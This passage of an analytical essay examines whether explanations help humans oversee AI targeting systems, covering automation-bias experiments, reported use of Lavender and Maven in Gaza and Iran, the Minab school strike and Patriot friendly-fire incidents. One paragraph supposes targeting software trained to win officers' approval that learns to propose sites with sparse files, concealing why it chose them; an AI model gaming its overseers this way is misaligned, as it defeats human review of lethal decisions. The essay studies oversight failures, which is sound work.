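Ignoring the labels did not make the cadets reliable either. In the clear films, they made the right decision an estimated 94% of the time when a figure in military clothing drew a rifle under a wrong label, but only 32% of the time when he drew an unusually shaped camera, so they would usually have shot him. A correct label, which would have identified the camera, made no detectable difference overall. Good advice might have prevented some of these simulated deaths, so a safeguard that only made people more suspicious of machines would carry its own risks. Kahn and colleagues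 cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output.

### When researchers add the explanation

None of these experiments gave participants a reason for the advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested advice with explanations on civilian tasks. They noted that several earlier studies had found people decide more accurately when an AI explains its recommendations, but that the AI in those studies was much better at the task than the people were. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone identified 51% of reviews correctly, the AI alone 87%, and people helped by the AI 75%. The people would have done better by copying the AI every time. In such a task, an explanation can raise accuracy just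 by making people follow the AI more often, as the reassuring explanation did in the example of 1,000 nominations.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers, of whom about 100 completed each version of the experiment. Some decided whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, and others answered logic questions from an American law school entrance test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. One group worked alone, another saw the AI's recommendation with a confidence figure, and the remaining groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or phrases that supported the recommendation. For the logic questions, it was an argument of at most two sentences, adapted or written by a person.

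Working with the AI improved people's accuracy. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time, and people who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence figure were right 89% of the time, which was also better than the AI alone. Adding an explanation changed this to 88%, a difference well within chance. Explanations had no significant benefit on the other two tasks either. Replacing the machine's highlights with ones that a person had chosen also didn't help significantly, so poor explanations were probably not the main problem.

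The overall averages combine two opposing effects. Explaining the AI's recommendation tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, the explanation made them less accurate in two of the three tasks, the beer reviews and the logic questions. Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. This matters for approving strikes because the human approver is there mainly to catch the machine's errors.

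On the book reviews, however, explaining the recommendation improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews unaided, and the researchers told them after each answer whether it was right. The researchers suggest that participants saw the AI make obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less, much as the Australian cadets did. The AI made only 8 mistakes in each set of 50 reviews and 7 in the 20 logic questions, so a different selection of mistakes could have given a different result. The study is therefore better evidence that explanations can increase deference to a wrong machine than that they usually do.

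To make explanations less one-sided, the researchers also showed some groups the evidence for both of the AI's top two answers. An "adaptive" version did this only when the AI's confidence was low and otherwise explained just the top answer. People who saw the adaptive version agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, as intended, but this did not significantly improve their final accuracy. A person can realise that a recommendation is doubtful without knowing the right answer. An approver's job is somewhat easier, because she can refuse or delay a strike without working out what the vehicle is.

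The logic questions in Bansal's study come closest to an officer reading a language model's reasons. The researchers wrote arguments for wrong options in the same tone and at the same length as those for the right ones, so readers could not tell them apart by style. Language models can also write fluent support for a wrong answer, and the study shows that well-written reasons can mislead readers. But it used human-written arguments about exam questions, so it does not show how officers would respond to a current language model.

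A machine that speaks fluently may be slightly more persuasive, even when it gives no reasons. In Holbrook's online experiment, people reversed their judgement 65.1% of the time when a machine displayed its disagreement in a text box, and 68.9% of the time when the same machine talked to them and responded to their choices.

### Why the cost of checking matters

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer a possible reason for these mixed results. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking a machine against the benefit, and that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking easier. They tested this with mazes that people solved with help from a simulated AI. Finding a way out of a large maze takes a long time, but anyone can check a drawn route by tracing it to see whether it runs through a wall.

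The idea can be written as a simple inequality. Checking a nomination is worthwhile if

p × d × L > c,

where p is the chance that the nomination is wrong, d is the chance that the check would reveal this, L is the harm of letting the error through, and c is the cost of the check in time and effort. Few officers would calculate this, but an officer with a queue of nominations has to decide somehow which of them deserve a closer look.

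An explanation can change several of these terms at once. It helps if it lowers c or raises d, so that a quick look exposes a mistake. It does harm if it merely sounds convincing, because the officer lowers her own estimate of p and checks less. This can happen even when the explanation is faithful. If the software responded to the long shape on the back of a lorry, an explanation that cites the shape is true, and an officer who also sees the shape may find it persuasive.

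In an invented example, an officer has 100 minutes to review 100 target nominations, 10 of which are wrong. Checking a nomination against the original footage and intelligence takes 10 minutes and reveals 80% of errors. She has time to check 10 nominations this way, which will include one error on average, so she can expect to catch 0.8 errors. Checking an explanation takes one minute, so she can check all 100. If this reveals half of the errors, she catches five. If it reveals only 5% of them, she catches 0.5 on average, fewer than if she had ignored the explanations and checked 10 nominations against the original material.

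Checking an explanation must take less effort than redoing the task, and the check must expose errors. Bansal's highlights could save little effort, because a review took only about 17 seconds to judge. They also drew attention to the words that supported the AI's answer and away from those that contradicted it. In one example from the paper, a review opens positively and ends negatively, and a reader who saw only the opening highlighted could easily stop there. The arguments for the logic questions also saved little effort, because judging whether an argument is sound takes much the same reasoning as answering the question.

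The same tests apply to the explanations an officer might see next to a nomination. A counterfactual about the tube on a vehicle's bed does well if she has a sharp picture, because she can look for the tube in a second or two. A heatmap is as quick to check but exposes only some errors. A paragraph that cites six intelligence reports may be the most informative, but to check it she would have to open all six, and she may not have access to them.

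Confidence figures can help people find some of an AI's errors. When Bansal and colleagues divided each set of 50 reviews at the AI's median confidence, the less confident half contained seven of the eight mistakes. People could therefore use the confidence figure to decide which reviews to check, which helps explain why the highlights added so little. The figure could not help them find the eighth mistake, which the AI had made with high confidence. Explanations would be most valuable for errors like this one, which Bansal and colleagues suspect people found difficult and time-consuming to identify.

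Designers can also try to make people think harder without changing the explanation. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) studied "cognitive forcing functions", interface features that push people to reason analytically before they accept advice. Holbrook and colleagues report that these reduced overtrust in a task about planning healthy meals, and suggest that such measures might also help with life-or-death decisions. For example, an interface might make the officer deliberate before it reveals the recommendation, or show the recommendation only if she asks for it.

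The results of the drone experiments give some reason for caution. Participants had to commit to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still abandoned it when the robot disagreed. Answering first helps when a person has evidence to consider. Participants in the aircraft experiments also answered first, whereas an officer who reviews nominations usually sees the software's answer first and may never form her own view. In that respect, the experiments may underestimate how much the software's answer would influence her.

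A 2025 review of work on automation bias and explainable AI, by Romeo and Conti and cited by Kahn and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. They report that the bias is reduced most by measures that get people to engage critically with a system's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people with little background in AI. This fits the account based on the effort of checking, because a simplistic explanation exposes few errors and one that is hard to follow takes a lot of effort to check.

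### From experiments to targeting

No experiment described here tested explanations on officers who approve real strikes. The participants were members of the public, students, online workers and cadets, and Kahn and colleagues call for studies of non-commissioned officers and of officers in mid-career or later. Experience could make officers rely on the machine less or more. People who are good at a task tend to trust their own judgement more, and in the survey by Horowitz and Kahn, those with perfect practice scores switched after AI advice less often than those who got every practice round wrong (18% against more than 25%). But years of good results with one system may persuade an officer that she can stop checking it.

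Higher stakes should make people more careful, because a larger L justifies more effort. The drone experiments suggest that this has limits. Participants said they took the task seriously, and they were more cautious in one respect, as they were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian". To approve a wrong nomination, an approver would have to accept that civilians are enemies, so the average reversal rates may overstate how readily people would go along with a wrongful strike. However, fatigue makes checking harder and urgency makes it riskier, just when checking matters most, and nobody in these experiments had been awake all night or feared that a delay would get their comrades killed.

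The error rate is an even bigger difference. In the three aircraft and drone experiments, the advice was no better than chance, and armies are unlikely to field targeting software that performs so badly. More accurate software would pass fewer errors to the officer. But Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make *more* automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An officer who has checked 200 nominations and found nothing wrong will reasonably expect the next one to be right, so she has little reason to look for an error. If only one nomination in 300 is wrong, she has also had little practice at recognising one.

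Rare errors also make it hard to find out whether explanations help. Suppose that officers miss half of the wrong nominations, and that an army hopes an explanation will cut this to 35%. By a standard calculation, a trial with a good chance of detecting that improvement would need about 170 wrong nominations with the explanation and 170 without it. If one nomination in 300 is wrong, officers would have to review about 51,000 nominations in each condition. Researchers can plant extra errors to save time, but reviewers who keep finding errors become more suspicious than they would be in service. One compromise is to plant a few errors among ordinary exercises over many months. The trial should also include a group that sees only confidence figures, since Bansal's study shows how easily researchers can credit an explanation with an improvement that a confidence figure would produce just as well.

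Such a trial would still measure only errors of commission. The aircraft experiments could not measure errors of omission, because participants in rounds without advice had no chance to revise their answer. Explanations may make errors of omission more likely in targeting, because an officer who spends her minute checking why the software called a vehicle a launcher has less time to look at the buildings around it.

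Experiments on individuals also leave out the organisation's influence on errors. Kahn and colleagues note that if standard procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from decisions made higher up, not from the operator's bias. A commander who allows 20 seconds per nomination also limits the checks an operator can make, however good the explanation or the operator's training.

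## What has human approval of targets amounted to in recent wars?

Armed forces have already used software to propose targets on a large scale, in Gaza from 2023 and in Iran from February 2026. In both wars, the military said that people made the decisions. Whether those people could have stopped a mistaken strike depends on whether they had four things: an explanation of why the software proposed the target, time to use it, independent evidence about the target, and the standing to refuse. An approver has that standing if she can turn a target down without having to prove the software wrong or fearing for her career. She can sometimes do without the explanation, like the officer who saw on video that a flagged man was unarmed. But an explanation achieves little if she lacks any of the other three.

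Much of the evidence about these wars comes from people who spoke anonymously. It should be weighed differently from official statements, which serve the interests of the armed forces that issue them, and from independent findings that outsiders can check.

### The Gospel and Lavender

In November 2023, +972 Magazine's *'A mass assassination factory'*, a joint investigation with its Israeli sister publication Local Call, described the Gospel, a system that proposes buildings and other structures for Israel to bomb. The investigation drew on interviews with seven current and former Israeli intelligence officials, according to Common Dreams' *Israel's AI-Aided Bomb Targeting Creates Massacre 'Factory' in Gaza*. According to one account in the investigation, a person reviewed each target before an attack but did not need to spend much time on it. The reporters attributed the destruction to wider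 permission to bomb non-military targets and looser limits on expected civilian casualties, as well as to the software.

Lavender, which +972 revealed in April 2024, marks people instead of buildings. Six Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that it had marked tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects, and that the army had given officers sweeping approval to adopt its lists. According to the passage reproduced in Longreads (2024), officers did not have to check thoroughly why the machine had chosen someone or examine the raw intelligence behind the choice. One source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the target was male. Fortune (2024) notes that the military had previously allowed assassinations only after a thorough assessment had found the target to be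 a senior Hamas operative.

Checking a target's sex would reveal if Lavender had marked a woman by mistake, but it couldn't distinguish a militant from any other man. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) repeats +972's figure of a 10% error rate for Lavender, and a commentary in +972 Magazine adds that officers knew about the misidentifications when they approved targets. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve 1,000 names in about five and a half hours, and about 100 would be wrong if the check caught none of the errors. The 10% figure also comes from testimony, and its meaning depends on whom the army counted as a militant.

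Rushing human reviewers can do harm even when they have something to check. *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026) cites University of Pennsylvania experiments in which a 30-second limit roughly tripled the odds that people would follow a faulty AI instead of overriding it.

The Israeli military confirmed that its intelligence officers use AI but disputed this account of the human role. It said that the output is only advisory and that people still make the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The two accounts are partly compatible, because an officer who glances at a name for 20 seconds still formally makes the decision. They differ on how much thought went into it, and the testimony of six people cannot establish what every unit did. The Guardian published a similar account, but The Conversation points out that it used the same sources,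 so it is not separate corroboration.

### Maven and language models

The Pentagon's main targeting software is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 data inputs. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Maven can suggest targets, help staff rank them and match them with munitions, which reduces hours or days of planning to minutes. Lewis-Kraus writes in *Как Project Maven внедрил ИИ в цепочку поражения целей*, a Russian translation of his New Yorker article, that going from finding a target to striking it takes four mouse clicks.

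Maven also gives its users access to language models, including Anthropic's Claude. Reporters disagree about what Claude does there. Albergotti writes that it scans and summarises documents, whereas Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports that it ranks targets and drafts legal justifications. The technology writer Kevin Baker, whom Lewis-Kraus quotes, thinks the attention to Claude distracts from Maven, which existed for years before it had language models. Even if Claude only summarises documents, an approver who reads the summary instead of the documents depends on it to include any detail that would make her refuse.

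American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Other armies are also expanding their use of AI. *The Real Skynet Trap* (Thorne, 2026) cites a statement by Ukraine's defence ministry that its forces use more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision. It is unclear from this count how many of them wait for a person's approval.

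### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. A United Nations fact-finding mission later found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. The Pentagon had not published its own inquiry by 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The fullest account of the inquiry is a Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which draws on anonymous officials directly involved in it.

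The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound. Commercially available satellite images show separating walls and entrances by 2017 and a football pitch in 2018. The officials said some American analysts noticed the changes. One logged them in 2019, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. It kept listing the site as a facility of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

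Staff fed the listing into Maven along with other potential targets, and the site became a recommended target for the first day. Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders traditionally examine a target before an attack. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, a New Indian Express summary of Bloomberg's reporting, reports that confidence in the military classification was high at every stage.

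Having several reviewers protects well against error only if they don't all make the same mistake. Suppose each of five reviewers has an even chance of noticing that a target is wrong. If they judge independently, all five will miss it about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). If they all rely on the same outdated record, they will probably all miss it, and adding a sixth reviewer who uses that record won't help.

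A civilian-harm team could have supplied independent evidence, since its work includes mapping the civilians around a target. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut these teams by about 90%, and the one at Central Command, which carried out the attack, had gone from ten people to one. No team member reviewed the site. It remains unclear why some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. If they took the lack of a warning as reassurance, they made an error of omission, a form of automation bias. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

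The former officials who spoke to Albergotti in March blamed people. They thought the compound had probably long been on American target lists, and that software comparing old and new images might have caught the change. Gupta reports that a former senior defence official cautioned the Washington Post against assuming that Maven had nominated the school. These accounts came out six months before Bloomberg's and are compatible with it, since people could have put the site on a list years ago and Maven could then have recommended it for the first day.

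An explanation of Maven's recommendation would probably not have saved the school. A faithful explanation would have included the site's classification as a Revolutionary Guard facility, which the reviewers already believed. Showing reviewers when someone last confirmed what the building was might have helped more, by giving them a reason to look again. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the imagery was seven years old. Images from that time should already have shown the walls and entrances, so re-examining even those might have been enough.

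### A false report about a Chinese ship

Another American case ended without casualties. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the military had prepared to act on a report that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Hindustan Times' summary, *US military AI blunder*, an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked a chatbot to examine intelligence about the ship. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and officials treated it as one.

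Two of CNN's sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and that aircraft were already in the air. Officials then examined the report more closely, discovered that AI had helped produce it, and found the mistake about the cargo.

The standard format had hidden where the claim came from, which was what a reviewer most needed to know. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, says in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question their sources. She argues that AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing much less of the data behind it. A well-written paragraph of reasons could have made this problem worse. A list of sources, with a note of which statements a chatbot had inferred, would have given reviewers something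 to check.

The table compares the approvers' positions in the three cases. The Lavender column relies on the officers' testimony, the Minab column mainly on officials' accounts of the unpublished inquiry, and the last column on CNN's sources.

| | Lavender | Minab | Chinese ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Officers did not have to examine the machine's reasons | No account of what reasons, if any, Maven displayed | A standard report that concealed the chatbot's part |
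| Time | About 20 seconds per person | Days for more than 1,000 targets | Enough for a late second look |
| Independent evidence | Officers did not have to consult the raw intelligence | It existed, but outside the target database | Reviewers found the error on closer examination |
| Standing to refuse | People decide, according to the army | People decide, according to Central Command | Officials called the operation off |

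Nobody describes what happened to an officer who rejected a name from Lavender, or whether anyone at Central Command felt free to delay a target when the White House wanted an overwhelming first day. The ship is the only one of the three cases with a recorded refusal, which came when somebody questioned the report instead of accepting its format. Luck may have played a part; Keating notes that CNN's account doesn't make clear exactly how the error came to light.

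### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

While Maven's users were working with Claude, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over what the military could do with it. The Innovator reports that Anthropic wanted guardrails to explicitly prevent Claude from powering fully autonomous weapons or conducting mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded the right to use it for "all lawful purposes", so that the United States could keep pace with countries such as China. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Lewis-Kraus writes that the ban did not take effect immediately and that the bombing of Iran began 12 hours later. Gupta adds that Pentagon users resisted the phase-out and estimated that recertification could take 12 to 18 months.

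Anthropic's limit on weapons applied to fully autonomous ones. In Iran, by all these accounts, Maven recommended targets and people approved them, so the limit apparently would not have ruled out that use. A rule against fully autonomous weapons requires a person to approve an attack, but it doesn't ensure that she has the time or evidence to do so well.

### Is the approver a false comfort?

In *Perché pensare che gli esseri umani possano intervenire in una guerra*, the Italian version of his April essay for MIT Technology Review, the cognitive neuroscientist Uri Maoz (2026) argues that human control over a war fought with AI is an illusion, even with people in the loop. Because these systems are opaque, an overseer cannot fully understand what a system has calculated before she approves its proposal. She sees the proposal but not the aim that produced it, so her approval offers false comfort.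 Maoz wants much more research into the inner workings of AI.

This could mislead even a careful officer. Suppose developers train targeting software to propose buildings that officers will approve. Officers hesitate when a file contains conflicting evidence, so the software learns to propose buildings with little information on file. An officer with plenty of time would find no evidence against striking such a building, and she wouldn't know that the software had chosen it for that reason.

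The opposing view is that human approval failed in these wars because of policy and the pace of operations, and that better procedures could fix this. Commanders have long used missiles without understanding the guidance algorithms. They need to know how well a weapon performs and when it fails, and they could demand the same information about targeting software. At Minab, the record was wrong, the analyst's note was in a separate system, and nobody consulted the people whose job was to look for civilians. Nothing in the accounts points to a hidden aim. In *Losing the Loop* (2026), written for the National Defense University, Annett and Giordano accept that growing autonomy can erode human decision-making, but they propose a system for keeping people involved.

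Better checking would also be feasible, at least for fixed sites. Working ten-hour days, 34 people could independently check 1,000 targets in three days, spending an hour on each. The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams probably had several times that many staff before the cuts. Moving targets are harder to check because they may not stay in place for an hour.

But armies may not want to spend the hour. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that commanders use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. War Room (2024), a publication of the US Army War College, predicts that people under pressure to keep up with such systems will bundle decisions and defer too much to the machine's recommendations. If so, a rule requiring careful review will not last long unless commanders also limit how many targets they accept in a day.

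Some of the changes since Minab rely on more AI. Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. Central Command has tightened its procedures and expanded its own AI checks, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Such checks could well have caught the error at Minab, but they also give staff a better reason to trust a target when Maven flags nothing, which will be dangerous when the checks miss something. Jack Shanahan, the first director of Project Maven, warned Albergotti about the risk of "short-circuiting critical human review".

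On the evidence so far, the procedural explanation fits Minab and the Chinese ship better than Maoz's does. It also fits much of the testimony about Lavender, since the army chose not to require anyone to look at the raw intelligence. But errors that are easy to trace are more likely to appear in this evidence. An investigator can find an outdated database entry but might never discover why a model selected one building over another if the reason was not recorded. The lack of known cases that fit Maoz's explanation is therefore only weak evidence against it.

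## What can a supervisor with only a veto do with an explanation?

If a supervisor on the loop does nothing, the attack goes ahead, whereas an officer who has to approve each strike can prevent one by doing nothing. To stop a wrong attack, the supervisor has to notice the problem, understand it well enough to act, and halt the weapon in time. Puscas describes monitoring a system and overriding it as two critical means of control that an interface provides. An explanation might help the supervisor understand what she is monitoring, but reading it leaves her less time to intervene.

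The supervisor often has very little time, because armed forces automated these weapons for speed. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) traces autonomous air defence to the 1960s, when existing systems seemed too slow to stop low-flying anti-ship missiles. Bode writes that people in or on the loop of air defence systems often have only a couple of seconds to decide.

### The time condition

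A supervisor can stop an engagement only if

noticing + reading + checking + aborting < T,

where each term is a length of time, and T runs from the first sign of the engagement on her screen to the last moment at which she can stop it.

Suppose the sailor who supervises the warship's gun has 12 seconds to stop it from firing after it selects a target. She takes 3 seconds to notice the selection, 4 to check the object on a second sensor and 2 to throw the switch that holds fire. That is 9 seconds, so she can stop the gun. If she also spends 6 seconds reading why the software classed the object as a missile, she needs 15, and the gun fires before she can stop it.

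She could read the explanation instead of checking the second sensor, which would take 11 seconds. But she would then lose her independent check, which is more likely than the explanation to reveal that the radar data are misleading.

A very short explanation could still fit in the sailor's 3 spare seconds, which is long enough to read about 12 words at an ordinary speed. She could learn from "No transponder reply", for instance, that the object has not identified itself by radio and that she should look for other signs that it is a friendly aircraft. If this makes her check faster, the explanation may even save time.

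These times are averages. If her times without an explanation follow a bell curve with a mean of 9 seconds and a standard deviation of 2 seconds, she will overrun the 12 seconds about 7% of the time. A navy that wants a dependable veto therefore has to plan for her slower responses.

### Several engagements at once

Now suppose the gun's software selects three objects at once and the sailor has 12 seconds for all of them. She notices them at 3 seconds and finishes checking the first at 7 and the second at 11. That leaves her 1 second, but an abort takes 2. She can properly supervise only one of the three engagements.

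The same difficulty arises when one person supervises many weapons. Suppose each drone in a group hunting military vehicles begins an attack about once every ten minutes, again with a 12-second window. The supervisor spends 7 seconds on each attack she allows, since she doesn't need to abort it. The table assumes attacks begin at random times. Its last column gives the share that begin less than 4 seconds after the previous one, too soon for her to check both and still stop the second.

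| Drones | Attacks per minute | Seconds of work per minute | The same, with a 6-second explanation of each attack | Attacks that begin too soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 14 | 26 | 12% |
| 60 | 6 | 42 | 78 | 33% |
| 100 | 10 | 70 | 130 | 49% |

With 20 drones, the supervisor is idle three-quarters of the time, yet about one attack in eight still comes too soon after another. With 60 drones, she can just about keep up on average, but if she also read explanations, she would need 78 seconds of attention in every minute. Slower drones that gave her a minute to veto each attack would help her handle attacks that begin close together, but she still wouldn't have enough time to read the explanations.

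Drones in a swarm also coordinate, which makes their behaviour harder to explain. One drone may attack a particular truck because its neighbours have already taken the other targets. To understand why it attacked that truck, the supervisor would need an account of what the whole swarm was doing.

*Meaningful Human Command* proposes a different role for people as the number of robots per person grows. It argues that control assumes a kind of micromanagement, and that people should instead command robots much as officers command subordinates under the doctrine of "mission command". A commander states the operation's purpose, sets constraints and an acceptable level of risk, and monitors progress. The supervisor would no longer have to judge every attack, but some attacks would happen without anyone judging them. This approach also requires machines that can act on a commander's intent, and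 the paper answers "Yes and No" when it asks whether machines can meet several of the principles of mission command.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work with it as an engineering psychologist for the US Army. The crew must authorise each engagement in Patriot's semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless someone halts it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely. The Army originally told crews not to use the automatic mode, but ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to approve each shot, and the Army came to rely on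 it after the 1991 Gulf War.

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait while a Patriot crew nearby watched for ballistic missiles. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force's inquiry, reports that a symbol on the crew's radar display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. The system sent the aircraft an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and received no answer. The crew had about one minute to decide. The battery launched a missile that killed both men in the Tornado.

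This crew may have had more than a veto. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew "launched the missile", which suggests that they approved the shot. Hawley implies that the battery was in automatic mode, in which case they failed to stop the launch. The inquiry also lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, but there the word means that the battery was cut off from its headquarters.

The defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world instead of those Iraq was known to have, and the descending Tornado met these criteria. Its IFF equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power, that the aircrew did not know about. The battery had not loaded the simpler IFF codes that all coalition aircraft used, which might have identified the Tornado. The battery's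 communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew depended on a radio relay through another unit and had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

The crew could have spent 6 of their 60 seconds reading an explanation and still had time to check something else. But they would have learned from a faithful explanation that the object was descending like an anti-radiation missile and had not answered the challenge. Both statements were true, and together they would have made the classification more convincing. A note that the battery had never sent the simpler IFF challenge would have been more useful, because the crew would have seen that the lack of a reply meant little. A fuller picture of friendly aircraft might also have helped. So might waiting, since the inquiry found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.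 But the Army had trained crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system".

After this shootdown, commanders tried to add a second check. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no missile could leave until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, Hawley writes, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. An officer at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries would then fire automatically. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own radar and found an American F/A-18 instead. The pilot, who according to The Register (2004) was flying back to his aircraft carrier, died instantly.

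An explanation of why the software reported a ballistic missile might have exposed the false track if it had shown that no other sensor had detected the object. But the officer's own mistake was about what the weapon would do next. A one-line warning on his screen that ready launchers would fire automatically would have addressed that mistake and taken about 2 seconds to read. The most valuable explanation for a supervisor may be a plain statement of the weapon's mode and what will happen if she does nothing.

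An Army board later recommended reprimanding the officer because he had not ended the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this unfair and attributes it to hindsight. He thinks the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, points out that friendly flights outnumbered the enemy ballistic missiles Patriot engaged by more than 4,000 to one. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of the operation, while Patriot engaged nine missiles. Patriot shot down only about one friendly flight in 20,000, but two of its 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft, a rate of 18% that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. When friendly aircraft far outnumber targets, even a system that rarely mistakes one for a target can be wrong in a large share of its attacks.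 Knowing this would have given crews good reason to doubt any single alert, but they would not have learned it from an explanation of that alert.

### Boredom and lost skill

The time condition assumes an alert supervisor, but a person who watches a reliable machine has little to keep her alert. Major General Michael Vane, the commander who asked for Hawley's assessment of the shootdowns, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley thinks people are very poor at this kind of monitoring and that it is unrealistic to expect them to keep it up for long periods. If the sailor on the warship has seen nothing unusual for six hours and takes 7 seconds to notice an engagement instead of 3, her total rises from 9 seconds to 13, which is too late even if she reads nothing.

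People also lose the skills they leave to a machine. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing which found that 12 years of training mainly for ballistic missiles had weakened some of the skills needed to track aircraft. Hawley adds that after 1991 the Army used less experienced crews and trained them less. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. An explanation can't make up for poor training, because a supervisor who reads that an object "matches the descent profile of an anti-radiation missile" must already know which aircraft descend the same way.

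Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, see the Patriot incidents as part of a wider pattern. They catalogued automated features in 28 air defence systems and studied in detail how people and machines interacted in four that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. They argue that as automation advanced, operators changed from active controllers into monitors, with jobs that are "minimal but impossibly complex". Operators have too little to do for long periods, then suddenly too much. They also lack a workable idea of how the machine reaches its decisions, so they struggle to second-guess it.

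Bode and Watts discuss Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, which an Iranian crew shot down near Tehran in January 2020, killing all 176 people on board. The crew's Tor-M1 system can reportedly go from identifying a target to launching a missile in 8 seconds, and the crew had about 10 seconds to interpret the data. Their network had warned them of incoming cruise missiles, and they could not reach their superiors for authorisation. The airliner's speed, altitude and position in a civilian corridor should have identified it. Bode and Watts suspect that the system was in manual mode, because an airliner would not match the profile of a cruise missile. If so, the crew had to approve the shot, but this gave little protection because they had so little time and information.

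Bode and Watts argue that a person controls a weapon meaningfully only if she understands how it selects targets and where it is known to fail, understands the situation, and can scrutinise the machine's decisions instead of over-trusting them. Explanations could help her understand the weapon and scrutinise its decisions, though hardly within 10 seconds. They also conclude that, in some situations, human control over air defence has already become meaningless. Their cases support this for the moments when things went wrong. But Bode and Watts chose those cases because they ended in disaster, and when a supervisor stops a wrong engagement, there is often no public record of it. The study is therefore better evidence of how supervision fails than of how often it fails.

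Bode and Watts also discuss the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew made the opposite mistake and disregarded correct information. Supervisors have to know when to trust the machine, which is harder than learning to distrust it.

### Giving the supervisor a better chance

The simplest way to save reading time is to explain the weapon before it is used. A crew could learn in advance that the software may misclassify a descending aircraft with broken IFF as an anti-radiation missile. The screen would then need to show only a short code as a reminder. If the sailor on the warship takes 1 second to recognise the code, she needs 10 seconds in total, within the 12 available. Patriot crews could have been prepared in this way. Bode and Watts report that the Army knew before the war that Patriot sometimes misclassified objects, but did not address this by telling operators, and repeatedly claimed that a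 technical fix was coming.

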